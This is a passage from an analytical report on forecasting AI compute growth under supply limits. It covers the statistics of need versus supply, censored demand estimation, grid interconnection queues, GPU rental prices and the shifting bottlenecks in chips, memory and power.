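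Epoch AI's 2024 study includes correlations only between supplies, such as chips and power, so its result can't show how much a slump that reduces both need and supply would matter.

### Why the upper tail shrinks more

Uncertain supply changes the shape of a forecast as well as its average. The outcome exceeds a given level only if need and supply both exceed it, as *The Maximum and Minimum of Two IID Random Variables* (2015), a University of Regina course handout, explains. If need and supply each average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, each has a 16% chance of exceeding 120. If they are also independent, the chance that both exceed 120 is 2.5%, while the chance that at least one falls below 80, which is enough to pull the outcome below 80, is 29%.

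| | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need alone | 74.4 | 100 | 100 | 125.6 |
| Need with supply fixed at 100 | 74.4 | 100 | 92.0 | 100 |
| Need with independent, uncertain supply averaging 100 | 67.4 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 109.6 |

A fixed limit of 100 leaves the bottom half of the distribution unchanged and removes all outcomes above 100. Uncertain supply lowers the 90th percentile by 16 points but the 10th by only 7. A forecaster who shifts the whole range down by the same amount will therefore assign too much probability to very high outcomes.

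Fitting a normal curve to the new average can also give the wrong probabilities. Nadarajah and Kotz found that a normal approximation performs very poorly when the two standard deviations differ. In the fixed-supply case, a normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation would put about a quarter of its probability above 100, even though the outcome cannot exceed 100.

Rare disasters are an exception to the pattern because they change the range of outcomes differently from a steady shortage. Suppose supply has a 90% chance of being practically unlimited and a 10% chance of collapsing to 40, perhaps because of a war. The 90th percentile of the outcome falls only from 125.6 to about 124, while the 10th falls from 74.4 to 40.

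### Medians and means

The second row of the table has a median of 100 and a mean of 92.0, so a forecaster has to know which one a source reports. The difference can be much larger for estimates that span a factor of ten or more. Epoch AI's range for the largest training run in 2030 is 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 100 million. If the number of chips followed a lognormal distribution, a spread this wide would make the mean about twice the median, or nearly 200 million. The ratio of mean to median is e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, here about 1.17.

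Suppose need has the same distribution as chip supply. If the two are independent, the outcome has a median of 53 million and a mean of 81 million. If they are perfectly correlated, the median is 100 million and the mean is 198 million. In the correlated case, the mean outcome is almost double median supply but no higher than mean supply. Someone who compared the mean outcome with median supply would think the projection had exceeded its own supply limit. The reverse mistake, comparing median need with mean supply, makes supply look twice as plentiful as it is.

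### Discounting twice

A forecaster can subtract too much for shortages, usually because the starting trend comes from a period when supply was already short. Jaffee and Fair (1972), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, explain that the quantity traded in an unbalanced market generally differs from the quantity buyers wanted. Nelson and Maddala (1974), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium*, model the observed quantity as the smaller of supply and demand. Past sales of AI chips are therefore records of Y, the quantity traded, and treating them as records of D, the quantity buyers wanted, leaves out any unmet need.

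Suppose need tripled last year but supply grew only 2.5-fold, so buyers got five-sixths of what they wanted. A forecaster who takes the 2.5-fold growth in recorded sales as growth in need, and then multiplies it by five-sixths to allow for the shortage, will forecast 2.1-fold growth. If supply keeps growing 2.5-fold and the forecaster repeats the cut for three years, the forecast ends up 42% too low.

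The same error can go unnoticed in the minimum model. If supply averages 100 and need averages 140, the expected outcome is 99.0. A forecaster who sees sales of about 100 and enters 100 for need gets 88.7. The 10.3 difference comes entirely from mistaking recorded sales for need.

The recent trend in AI chip sales, growth of about 2.5-fold a year in computing power, carries this risk. An entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from March 2026 identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on chip production in 2025, so at least part of the trend already reflects a shortage. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold, but need may not have kept growing at that rate. The 2023 figure reflects a surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Epoch AI does not attribute the later slowdown to scarce supply. Epoch AI's figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 describes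 total available capacity over a longer period, so the difference between 3.3 and 2.5 doesn't measure the shortage either.

A further cut is justified when a limit will become tighter than it was during the period that produced the trend. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* makes this argument. It projects that growth, which has already slowed from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold a year, will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Lithography is a different limit from the memory and packaging that held back production in 2025, so including it does not necessarily count the same shortage twice. But the forecast reaches about 370 gigawatts in 2031 and describes this as well within what the machines could physically support, so the physical ceiling does not by itself require such a sharp slowdown. To the extent that the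 forecast extends the recent slowdown, it risks counting today's shortages again.

Nvidia's guidance already allows for the known shortage, so a forecaster should make further deductions only for other risks.

### Where the minimum model fails

The minimum rule gives too low an outcome when developers can substitute one input for another, because it assumes that inputs are used in fixed proportions, so that half the power always means half the compute. Developers can train for longer when power is scarce, and they can keep adding compute after they run out of new data. Epoch AI notes that, under a standard formula for how models improve with scale, a developer could use up to 3,000 times more compute than its data would normally justify before the benefit of extra compute fell to a tenth of the usual rate. A data shortage therefore reduces the benefit of extra compute gradually instead of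 setting a fixed limit on how much is worth using. The rule's error grows with the number of limits it wrongly treats as rigid.

**Mismatch.** National or global totals can overstate the outcome, because spare capacity in one place may not help buyers in another. Andreassen describes models that divide an economy into many small markets, some short of supply and others short of demand, and apply the minimum rule to each before adding up the results. In the memory market, Chinese cloud companies recently cut planned purchases of solid-state drives partly because they had trouble getting GPUs, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts to weather expected chip demand*. Drives were piling up while memory for AI servers remained scarce.

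A shortage raises the price, which reduces the amount buyers want. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports surging contract prices for memory in 2026, and Korea JoongAng Daily expects computer and phone makers to put less storage in their devices to offset higher component costs. In some versions of Nelson and Maddala's model, the price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand, so the direction of the price change helps show which of the two is limiting sales.

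If prices adjusted instantly, need would move to match supply and the loss in the minimum model would disappear. Slow adjustment can make the loss larger. Suppose supply averages 100 and need averages 140 at the current price, so a long queue of buyers keeps the expected outcome at 99.0. If suppliers raise prices until need averages 100, the queue disappears. If orders then weaken before suppliers lower prices, some capacity will sit idle, and the expected outcome drops to 88.7 when need and supply are independent.

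Long-term contracts slow these adjustments. The memory agreements that are now common last three to five years and set volumes in advance, with prices either fixed or limited to a range. Such contracts could keep chips selling through a slump, but Korea JoongAng Daily warns that customers may find it cheaper to pay a penalty and cancel.

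## How can need be measured when supply is short?

A forecaster can estimate need from what buyers bought or from what they asked for. Sales leave out unmet need, while requests overstate need because buyers who fear missing out may ask for too much or ask several suppliers for the same thing. For Nvidia, need next year is probably between the 170 that the company expects to sell and the 200 that customers appear to want.

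The estimate of unmet need depends heavily on where the true figure lies in that range, even though the range looks narrow. If customers have padded their forecasts by 10%, real need is about 182, and unmet need falls from 30 to 12. If they have padded them by 18%, there is no shortage.

### Estimating the demand that sales records miss

Airlines and hotels have dealt with this problem for decades. When a flight sells out, or an airline stops selling cheap tickets to keep seats for business travelers, the booking system stops recording demand. Statisticians call such records censored, because they show only that demand was at least as high as sales. *Unconstraining Methods for Revenue Management Systems under Small Demand* (Kourentzes, Li and Strauss, 2017) reports that booking restrictions applied 30% of the time, on average, in data from a car rental company.

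Counting the requests that a company turns away can overstate or understate need. One traveler may call a full hotel three times, and another may see that it is full and never call. In the market for AI compute, refusals rarely become public, but SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, a Chinese market report from September 2026, describes one. A customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month rental and found none available, although the highest rate in SMM's index was 87,000 yuan. This case shows that some demand went unmet at a high price, but not how much.

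Without a log, analysts estimate hidden demand statistically. Suppose a plane has 100 seats and its last five flights had 70, 80, 90, 100 and 100 bookings. Averaging the bookings gives a demand estimate of 88. Dropping the two full flights lowers the estimate to 80, which is worse, because those flights had the highest demand.

Expectation-maximization (EM) estimates how many passengers the full flights would have attracted with unlimited seats. It assumes that demand follows a particular distribution, here a normal one, and starts with a rough mean m and standard deviation s. The five recorded numbers give 88 and 11.7. The expectation step replaces each 100 with the average demand among flights that would have had more than 100 passengers:

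m + s × φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (100 − m) ÷ s

The functions φ and Φ are the same as in the formula for the expected outcome. Here z is 1.03, and the formula gives 88 + 11.7 × 1.55, or 106.1.

The maximization step recalculates the mean and standard deviation with 106.1 in place of each 100. The mean rises to 90.4 and the standard deviation to 14.6, which includes an allowance for the remaining uncertainty about demand on the full flights. Repeating both steps with these values raises the estimated demand on each full flight to 108.8 and the mean to 91.5. After more rounds, the estimates settle at a mean of about 93 and a standard deviation of about 18, with demand of roughly 112 on each full flight.

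Projection detruncation, a method from Boeing, follows the same cycle but replaces the conditional average with a percentile that the analyst chooses. With a setting of 0.5, it raises its demand estimate for each full flight to the level that demand has a 50% chance of exceeding, given that demand is above 100. On the first round, that level is 104.7, compared with 109.9 for a setting of 0.2. The analyst has to choose the setting by judgment, because it can't be determined from the booking records.

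*Better unconstraining of airline demand data in revenue management systems* (Weatherford and Pölt, 2002) compared six methods of estimating demand from censored bookings, using simulated data. Some were simple, such as ignoring the censoring. EM and projection detruncation were the most robust. As the share of censored records rose to between 60% and 80%, their estimates of average demand were 20% to 80% higher than those of the simple methods. Using actual bookings from a major US airline, Weatherford and Pölt found that better estimates could raise revenue by 2% to 12%.

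Ignoring censored demand can also make each forecast worse than the last. Suppose demand for full-fare tickets is equally likely to be 20 or 40, and an airline reserves as many seats for these customers as it has sold them on average. It starts by reserving 30. On busy days it turns 10 people away, so its records show sales of 20 or 30, an average of 25. It then reserves 25 seats, records average sales of 22.5, and eventually reserves only about 20, although demand still averages 30. Kourentzes and colleagues call this the spiral-down effect. A chip maker that planned capacity from past sales alone would make the same mistake.

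These methods are poorly suited to AI compute. Earlier research that Kourentzes and colleagues cite found that EM performs badly with small samples, and that other methods do better when every record is censored. Forecasters of chip demand have a few years of sales data, much of it from periods of shortage. If all five flights in the example had sold out, the records would fit an average demand of 150 about as well as one of 500.

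Some methods estimate unmet demand by extending the trend in bookings from before capacity sold out. If a hotel sells two rooms a day and fills up ten days before the date of stay, the trend implies 20 missed bookings. For AI compute, the equivalent is how far ahead capacity sells out. In spring 2026, *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that customers had already booked all capacity due to come online until August or September. That suggests far more unmet demand than if the same capacity had sold out on the day it opened, though estimating the amount would require the rate of bookings.

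### Duplicate requests in grid queues

Requests for electricity are the most public record of what data center developers want, and they have the opposite bias. A developer applies to a utility, which adds the project to a queue and studies how it would affect the grid. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) explains that some developers go "queue shopping" by applying in several places to see which can connect them soonest. A 500-megawatt project that applies to four utilities adds 2 gigawatts to the national total of requests.

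The amount of electricity that data centers request can depend heavily on the terms. AEP Ohio's queue shrank from 30 gigawatts to 13 after the state's regulator approved terms that require new data centers to pay for 85% of the electricity they request, for 12 years, whether or not they use it. The 17 gigawatts that left the queue may have included real projects that developers moved to another state or found too risky under the new terms, as well as duplicate and speculative requests. Some projects in the remaining 13 gigawatts may not go ahead either.

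Queues can also shrink quickly without such a large change in terms. Georgia Power's expected additions from large customers fell by 6 gigawatts between the second and third quarters of 2025 as projects left its pipeline. The company accounts for this risk by simulating thousands of outcomes. It assigns each project probabilities for whether it will choose Georgia and Georgia Power, when it will start and how much power it will draw. A 500-megawatt project with a 50% chance of choosing Georgia and, if it does, a 60% chance of choosing Georgia Power would add 150 megawatts on average. The forecast uses the median of the simulated totals. If the simulation treats projects as independent, it will understate the chance that an AI slump cancels many of them at once.

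The consultancy Grid Strategies found in November 2025 that utilities nationwide expected data centers to add about 90 gigawatts of demand by 2030. St. John's *Data-center power forecasts climb to unreachable heights* reports that the firm compared this figure with other ways of projecting growth and concluded that utilities might be overstating data center demand by as much as 40%. If that means 40% above a lower estimate, the lower estimate is about 65 gigawatts.

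However, part of the 25-gigawatt gap may be the unmet need that a forecaster is trying to measure, rather than false demand. Some of the alternative projections rest on analysis of technological bottlenecks, so they are closer to capacity-constrained projections than to estimates of need. If customers need a data center but can't get chips for it, the lower figure leaves the project out.

### How Texas discounts requests

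The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has published its discounts in unusual detail. Its rules require it to count some projects that have no signed contract if an officer of the local utility vouches for them in a letter. The data center growth that utilities expected by 2030 rose from 29.6 gigawatts in the 2024 forecast to 78 gigawatts in the 2025 forecast.

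ERCOT responded by comparing earlier requests with what happened. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, reported that large projects due in 2022 to 2024 started about 220 days late on average. Data centers due in those years drew 49.8% of the power they had requested. Of the demand that relied on officer letters and was due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, applies both percentages to a 100-megawatt data center with only an officer letter:

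100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 megawatts

The discount varies with the purpose of the forecast. The table shows how many megawatts ERCOT would count for a 100-megawatt data center.

| Purpose | With a signed contract | With only an officer letter | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General forecast, April 2025 | 49.8 | 27.6 | 180 days |
| Transmission planning, June 2025 | 100 | 27.6 | None |
| Forecast of fee revenue | 49.8 | About 10 | 365 days |

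The last row shows the discount for energy use over time instead of peak demand, assuming that ERCOT multiplies its two percentages in that case too. ERCOT wanted a cautious revenue forecast because an overestimate would leave its budget short, but in transmission planning, underestimating demand could leave the state with too few power lines. Each discount is reasonable for its purpose, but none is a neutral estimate that a compute forecaster can simply adopt.

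The percentages may also overlap. A project due in December 2024 that ran six months late would count as missing in February 2025, so the 55.4% already includes some of the delay that the general forecast subtracts separately. The 49.8% may rise, since data centers typically take several years to reach full operation. But both figures come from projects that were due before the recent surge in requests, and newer requests may be more speculative.

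Requests soon outgrew these corrections. By spring 2026, they had reached 445.8 gigawatts (ERCOT, 2026). Developers had submitted no studies for 321 gigawatts, and only 5.9 gigawatts was in operation. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) put peak demand in 2032 at 367.8 gigawatts before any adjustment, about four times the record of 91.3 gigawatts that Texas set in July. ERCOT had released the preliminary forecast with a warning that it was "not a prediction of what will be built".

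By late July, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, expected peak demand of roughly 175 gigawatts in 2032, KERA News' *ERCOT* (2026) reported. That lowers expected growth above the July record from about 276 gigawatts to 84, a cut of 70%.

ERCOT now also screens requests before studying them. To correct the 2032 forecast, it proposed either applying a historical completion rate again or counting only the large projects that qualified for a group study called Batch Zero. It preferred Batch Zero, partly because the study would lead to a transmission plan. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) explains that, to qualify for study, most developers had to show control of a site, sign a notarized statement and post financial security. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) gives the amount as $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million per gigawatt.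 That may deter a speculator with no funding, but a large company could easily post it for several alternative sites, since it is only about 0.1% of the $40 billion that Nvidia expects to earn from equipping a gigawatt with its Vera Rubin systems.

In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 66.4 gigawatts of projects in its most secure tier and 127.9 gigawatts in a tier for further study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It excluded 302.2 gigawatts. The 194 gigawatts that passed is more than twice the growth implied by Vegas's forecast, so the tests evidently let many doubtful requests through. Some of the excluded projects may be real, since they can enter a later study.

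A low completion rate doesn't prove that need was low, because projects also fail when developers can't get equipment or a grid connection. In August 2026, for example, ERCOT paused approvals to power up large data centers when the governor ordered an audit, and as of late November there was no public sign that it had resumed them. Those projects would lower the 2026 completion rate even if customers were waiting for them. ERCOT's discounts therefore estimate how much demand will connect. A forecaster who treats the discounted figure as need and then applies a separate limit on power will count the same shortage twice.

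### What prices add

Rental prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on queues. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year, and named purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. If prices rise while supply grows that fast, need at a constant price has almost certainly grown faster.

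How much faster need grows than supply depends on how buyers respond to prices. Suppose supply is fixed in the short run and the price rises 30% to bring demand down to match it. Need at the old price was then 1.3ᵉ times supply, where e is the price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%. Need exceeded supply by 5% if the elasticity is 0.2, by 30% if it is 1, and by 69% if it is 2. SemiAnalysis considers demand relatively inelastic for now, because customers earn several times what they spend on AI tools. If so, a large price increase may come from a fairly small shortage.

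The calculation can also understate or overstate the shortage. SemiAnalysis found that short-term rentals were sold out despite the price increases. Prices had therefore not risen enough to match demand with supply, and the calculation would understate the shortage. But part of the increase came from higher costs. When memory prices soared in January, server makers raised prices by even more, and some rental companies delayed or abandoned new capacity. These changes would raise rental prices even if customers wanted no more compute than before.

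Price indexes also disagree. SemiAnalysis tracks one-year contracts and put the H100 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (Asianet Newsable) cites Ornn Data figures for January to late October. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks providers' advertised prices, and *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports one provider's new rates.

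| Price | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% |
| H100 (Ornn Data) | January to October 2026 | +35% |
| B200, a newer chip (Ornn Data) | January to October 2026 | +120% |
| H200, the H100's successor (Ornn Data) | January to October 2026 | +160% |
| H100 at Nebius, on demand | From October 1, 2026 | +17% |
| Median for chips from 2020 to 2023, on demand (Sarı) | October 2024 to November 2026 | +19% |

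The 30% figure is therefore out of date for newer chips but still close for the H100. Price indexes can even move in opposite directions. In the first quarter of 2026, Ornn Data's H100 price fell to about 23% below its January level, according to the Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), while SemiAnalysis's contract price was climbing. A forecaster in March could have found evidence of either a glut or a shortage. Contract prices are the better guide to the whole market because contracts cover most rentals by value. Providers change their advertised on-demand prices only occasionally, so SemiAnalysis recommends watching how much on-demand capacity is in use instead.

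### Telling need from hoarding

High prices and full data centers can also result from hoarding. SemiAnalysis describes customers who refuse to give up rented GPUs because they might not get them back, and rental companies that buy hardware early to avoid the next price increase. Some customers sublet part of their clusters. If a company rents 1,000 GPUs, uses 700 and keeps 300 in reserve, its recorded demand is 1,000. If another company then requests 300 when none are available, total recorded demand rises to 1,300, although 1,000 would be enough for both.

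The most direct test is whether rented chips are busy. A cloud provider can measure processor activity or power use, which would separate the 700 busy GPUs from the 300 idle ones. Some idle capacity is legitimate, because a company that serves the public needs spare chips for busy hours, but reserves that stay idle for months are harder to explain. Outsiders rarely have these measurements. They can use a whole site's power use as a rough substitute, but it can be low for other reasons. Bessasparis and colleagues note that data centers served by the California utility PG&E peak at only about 67% of their rated load on average.

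Matching records by site and final customer would remove many duplicates. ERCOT has taken a step toward this with a survey of 461 data centers that includes questions about ownership, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). But it will keep individual responses confidential, so other utilities and compute forecasters can't check them against their own lists.

Making customers pay for what they reserve also helps measure need. Stephen Bessasparis, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, recommends upfront deposits and charges for unused power, partly to protect other customers from costs like those that followed the Washington nuclear bond default. This works less well for GPUs while rental prices are rising. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies now agree to pay more than 20%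 in advance on some contracts of four years or more. A company might do so because it needs the chips or because it expects to pay more later. Keeping a reservation while prices are falling is much stronger evidence of need.

Spending by AI customers is harder to inflate by hoarding chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which suggests that much of the new demand for compute was real. But revenue is a poor measure of the need for training compute, because developers pay for much of their training with investors' money, long before the models have customers.

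## Which limit binds, and how long does it last?

The scarcest input for AI compute has changed several times since 2023, and some inputs take much longer to expand than others. A forecaster who lowers a projection because of a shortage therefore also has to estimate when the shortage will end.

### The sequence of shortages

When demand for AI chips surged after the release of ChatGPT, advanced packaging was the first input to run short. Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the main packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used almost all of TSMC's packaging output.

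The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened in 2025 as the packaging shortage eased. This happened even though US export controls had just cut off China, a major buyer, because the four American designers were making more chips and putting more memory in each one. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. By the second half of 2025, the four companies were using nearly all the HBM in the world.

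Advanced logic wafers, which are made into processors, ran short in 2026. The main AI chip families moved that year to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which phone and computer makers were already using. Packaging also became scarce again. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC couldn't meet demand for packaging or for either of its two most advanced processes. In the first half of the year, analysts had expected the packaging shortfall to narrow from about 20% to 10% by December, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. By October, TSMC was reportedly considering raising packaging prices by up to 20%.

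The newest forecasts for memory disagree about when the shortage will end:

- Epoch AI expected in May 2026 that it would continue through 2027.
- The head of TeamGroup, which makes memory modules, sees no balance before the second half of 2028, Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* reports.
- SK hynix said in October that it would last until 2030, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*.

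Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because those customers are more willing to sign long contracts. SK hynix has already sold more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 under such contracts. Its forecast of a long shortage is therefore weaker evidence than its construction schedule. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that a $13 billion plant on that schedule will not open until 2030.

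None of these shortages stopped growth. NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier.

### What a share of supply can show

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. It therefore names packaging and memory as the bottlenecks of 2025. To calculate these shares, it multiplied each company's estimated chip production by the amount of each input per chip, then divided by world supply. It also adjusted for manufacturing time, since factories make the logic part of a chip about 16 weeks before shipment and package it about 8 weeks before shipment.

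The shares show how much the designers could gain by outbidding other customers. A group that uses 90% of a component's supply can buy at most 11% more until someone builds more capacity, while a group that uses 12% could in principle buy eight times as much. Epoch AI therefore calls logic a "softer" constraint in those years.

AI companies' share of a component's output is not enough to show whether the component is scarce. HBM and CoWoS have few uses outside AI, so AI companies would buy most of the output even in a glut. Logic wafers could have been scarce even though AI companies bought a low share, because other customers were using most of the rest.

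AI's share also depends on how broadly the analyst defines the component. Epoch AI's 12% covers processes from 3 to 5 nanometers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), projects that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. At 86%, AI companies could increase their supply by only another 16% by outbidding all other buyers, so a limit that was soft in 2025 would be nearly as hard as the limit on memory.

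Spending data are ambiguous too. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. Scarcity may have raised memory prices, but each chip also contained more memory. The price of an unchanged product is better evidence of scarcity. Sözcü reports that the contract price of a standard 16-gigabit memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Such chips are not HBM, but they compete with it for the same wafers.

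### The case that silicon binds first

Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued in March 2026 that cloud companies would spend more if they could get the chips. TSMC can't quickly add 3-nanometer capacity because it has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where chipmaking machines stand. The researchers expected the shortage to last two years.

Phone makers are the most likely source of extra wafers in the meantime. If TSMC moved a quarter of their 3-nanometer wafers to AI in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Those GPUs would also need memory, which is harder to divert. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. But HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, so the freed capacity would meet only about a quarter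 of that demand. They expected shipments to fall by only 10% to 15%, and thought that memory makers had already planned for it. Ordinary memory had also become about as profitable as HBM, which removed the usual reason to switch to HBM.

Epoch AI's 2024 study ranked power as the tightest limit on training runs in 2030, but a December 2025 article in its *AI energy use* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

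### The case for electricity

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, takes the opposite view. It starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity but can't get it to data centers.

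The most widely quoted estimate is Morgan Stanley's September 2026 projection that US data center developers would be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, or 34% of what they needed. CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain* notes that this figure already allowed for on-site generation and fuel cells. For comparison, all the AI data centers in the world had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

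Morgan Stanley has since raised its estimate of the shortfall to 38 gigawatts, according to Scenari Economici's *Allarme di Morgan Stanley*. The bank raised its estimate of need from 97 gigawatts to 116, partly by counting previously omitted storage and networking equipment. The shortfall is still about a third of need because the bank's implied estimate of supply also rose, from about 65 gigawatts to 78.

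The reported shortfall figures are inconsistent. The shortfall is reported as 70 gigawatts before emergency measures such as gas turbines, fuel cells and moving servers to Asia, and 38 gigawatts after them. But the listed measures total 56 gigawatts, which would leave a gap of 14 gigawatts. Forecasters should get the original report before using the breakdown.

The shortfall also depends heavily on the estimate of need. A forecaster who thinks Morgan Stanley overstates need could accept its supply figure and still expect a much smaller gap. The consultancy Rystad Energy doesn't publish a shortfall, but its construction forecast is at least as high as Morgan Stanley's. Rystad's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) implies that about 72 gigawatts will open in the United States in 2027 and 2028 alone, while Morgan Stanley's figure of 78 gigawatts also includes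 2026. The two firms may measure capacity differently, but they seem to agree roughly on how much developers will build.

A power shortage in the United States may not limit compute worldwide. Morgan Stanley expects 14 gigawatts of American companies' demand to move to Asia by 2030, though it doubts that other countries could absorb the whole shortfall. It also expects Nvidia to meet its 2027 forecast. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reports that a much smaller amount of US capacity, about 5 gigawatts, is likely to open in 2029, a year later than planned.

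### Testing the two views

If chips are the binding limit, finished data centers wait for equipment and chip prices rise. If power is the limit, chips pile up in storage and customers postpone deliveries. Morgan Stanley sees signs that power is the limit. The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure* quotes the bank's claim that there are "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them".

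Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that chips are the binding limit. Memory prices and GPU rental prices rose sharply, and Nvidia raised its sales forecast after securing more supply. Nvidia's largest customers also got their first Vera Rubin systems running in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation, which suggests that they had powered buildings ready. But these companies tend to get electricity first, so smaller buyers' experience may differ. Outsiders also can't count idle chips. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal column suggesting that even chipmakers may not know how many of their chips sit unused.

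Memory was probably the main limit on world supply in 2026, followed closely by advanced logic. Power could become the main limit in the United States in 2027 or 2028 if chip production grows as planned. TSMC, for instance, aims to raise packaging capacity from over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

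### How late are data centers?

Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that tracks energy projects, estimated in early 2026 that 30% to 50% of the large data center capacity due worldwide that year would probably open late. Developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts, but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. The other 11 had only been announced, and construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. If none of those 11 opened on time, 69% of the capacity would be late, so Sightline must have assumed that some projects would move faster or were further along than its records showed.

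News reports changed the estimate as they repeated it. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) applied it to the United States alone and described the projects as delayed or canceled. Sightline had counted only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* (2026). In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the estimate to a firm called Currence. Its figures are identical to Sightline's, including the 777 projects in the database, so it isn't independent confirmation.

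SemiAnalysis strongly disputes the estimate in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), which reports that satellite images show more than 5 gigawatts under construction by the two largest cloud companies alone. SemiAnalysis argues that Sightline mostly tracked large public announcements, many of them for projects that had inexperienced developers, no financing or equipment, and no chance of opening in 2026. SemiAnalysis had left such projects out of its 2026 forecast, so their delays didn't affect it. Over six months, it changed that forecast by about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, and readers can't check most of its site data.

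Both firms could be right, because they start from different lists. Sightline estimates how much announced capacity will be late, and SemiAnalysis forecasts how much will open. Even in Sightline's worst case, where half of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 is late, the other half would be nearly 1.5 times what developers built in 2025. Late projects from 2025 would add to that.

Other estimates suggest that a quarter to a third of capacity is usually late. Sightline found that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 was delayed. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 past the planned year. If a third of each year's planned capacity opens a year late and planned capacity doubles annually, the total for a given year is 17% below plan, because late projects from the year before make up part of the shortfall.

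Announcements for later years are less reliable. Rystad Energy expects 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced in the United States for 2027 to 2030, or 40%, to open in that period. Its figures imply a rate of 66% for 2027 and 2028 but only 26% for 2029 and 2030. A forecaster who applied the 40% rate to every year would expect too little capacity to open in the first two years and too much in the last two.

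Cancellations are also becoming more common. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites data from the news site Heatmap showing that developers canceled at least $260 billion of US projects by the end of September after local opposition, half of it in the last three months. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt, including chips, so the canceled projects total around 9 gigawatts, or more if their announced budgets excluded chips. SemiAnalysis argues that opposition mostly stops projects early, so few of these would have opened in 2026.

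### Epoch AI's lead-time model

Delays may also grow with the size of the investment. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait for new compute at each level of spending.

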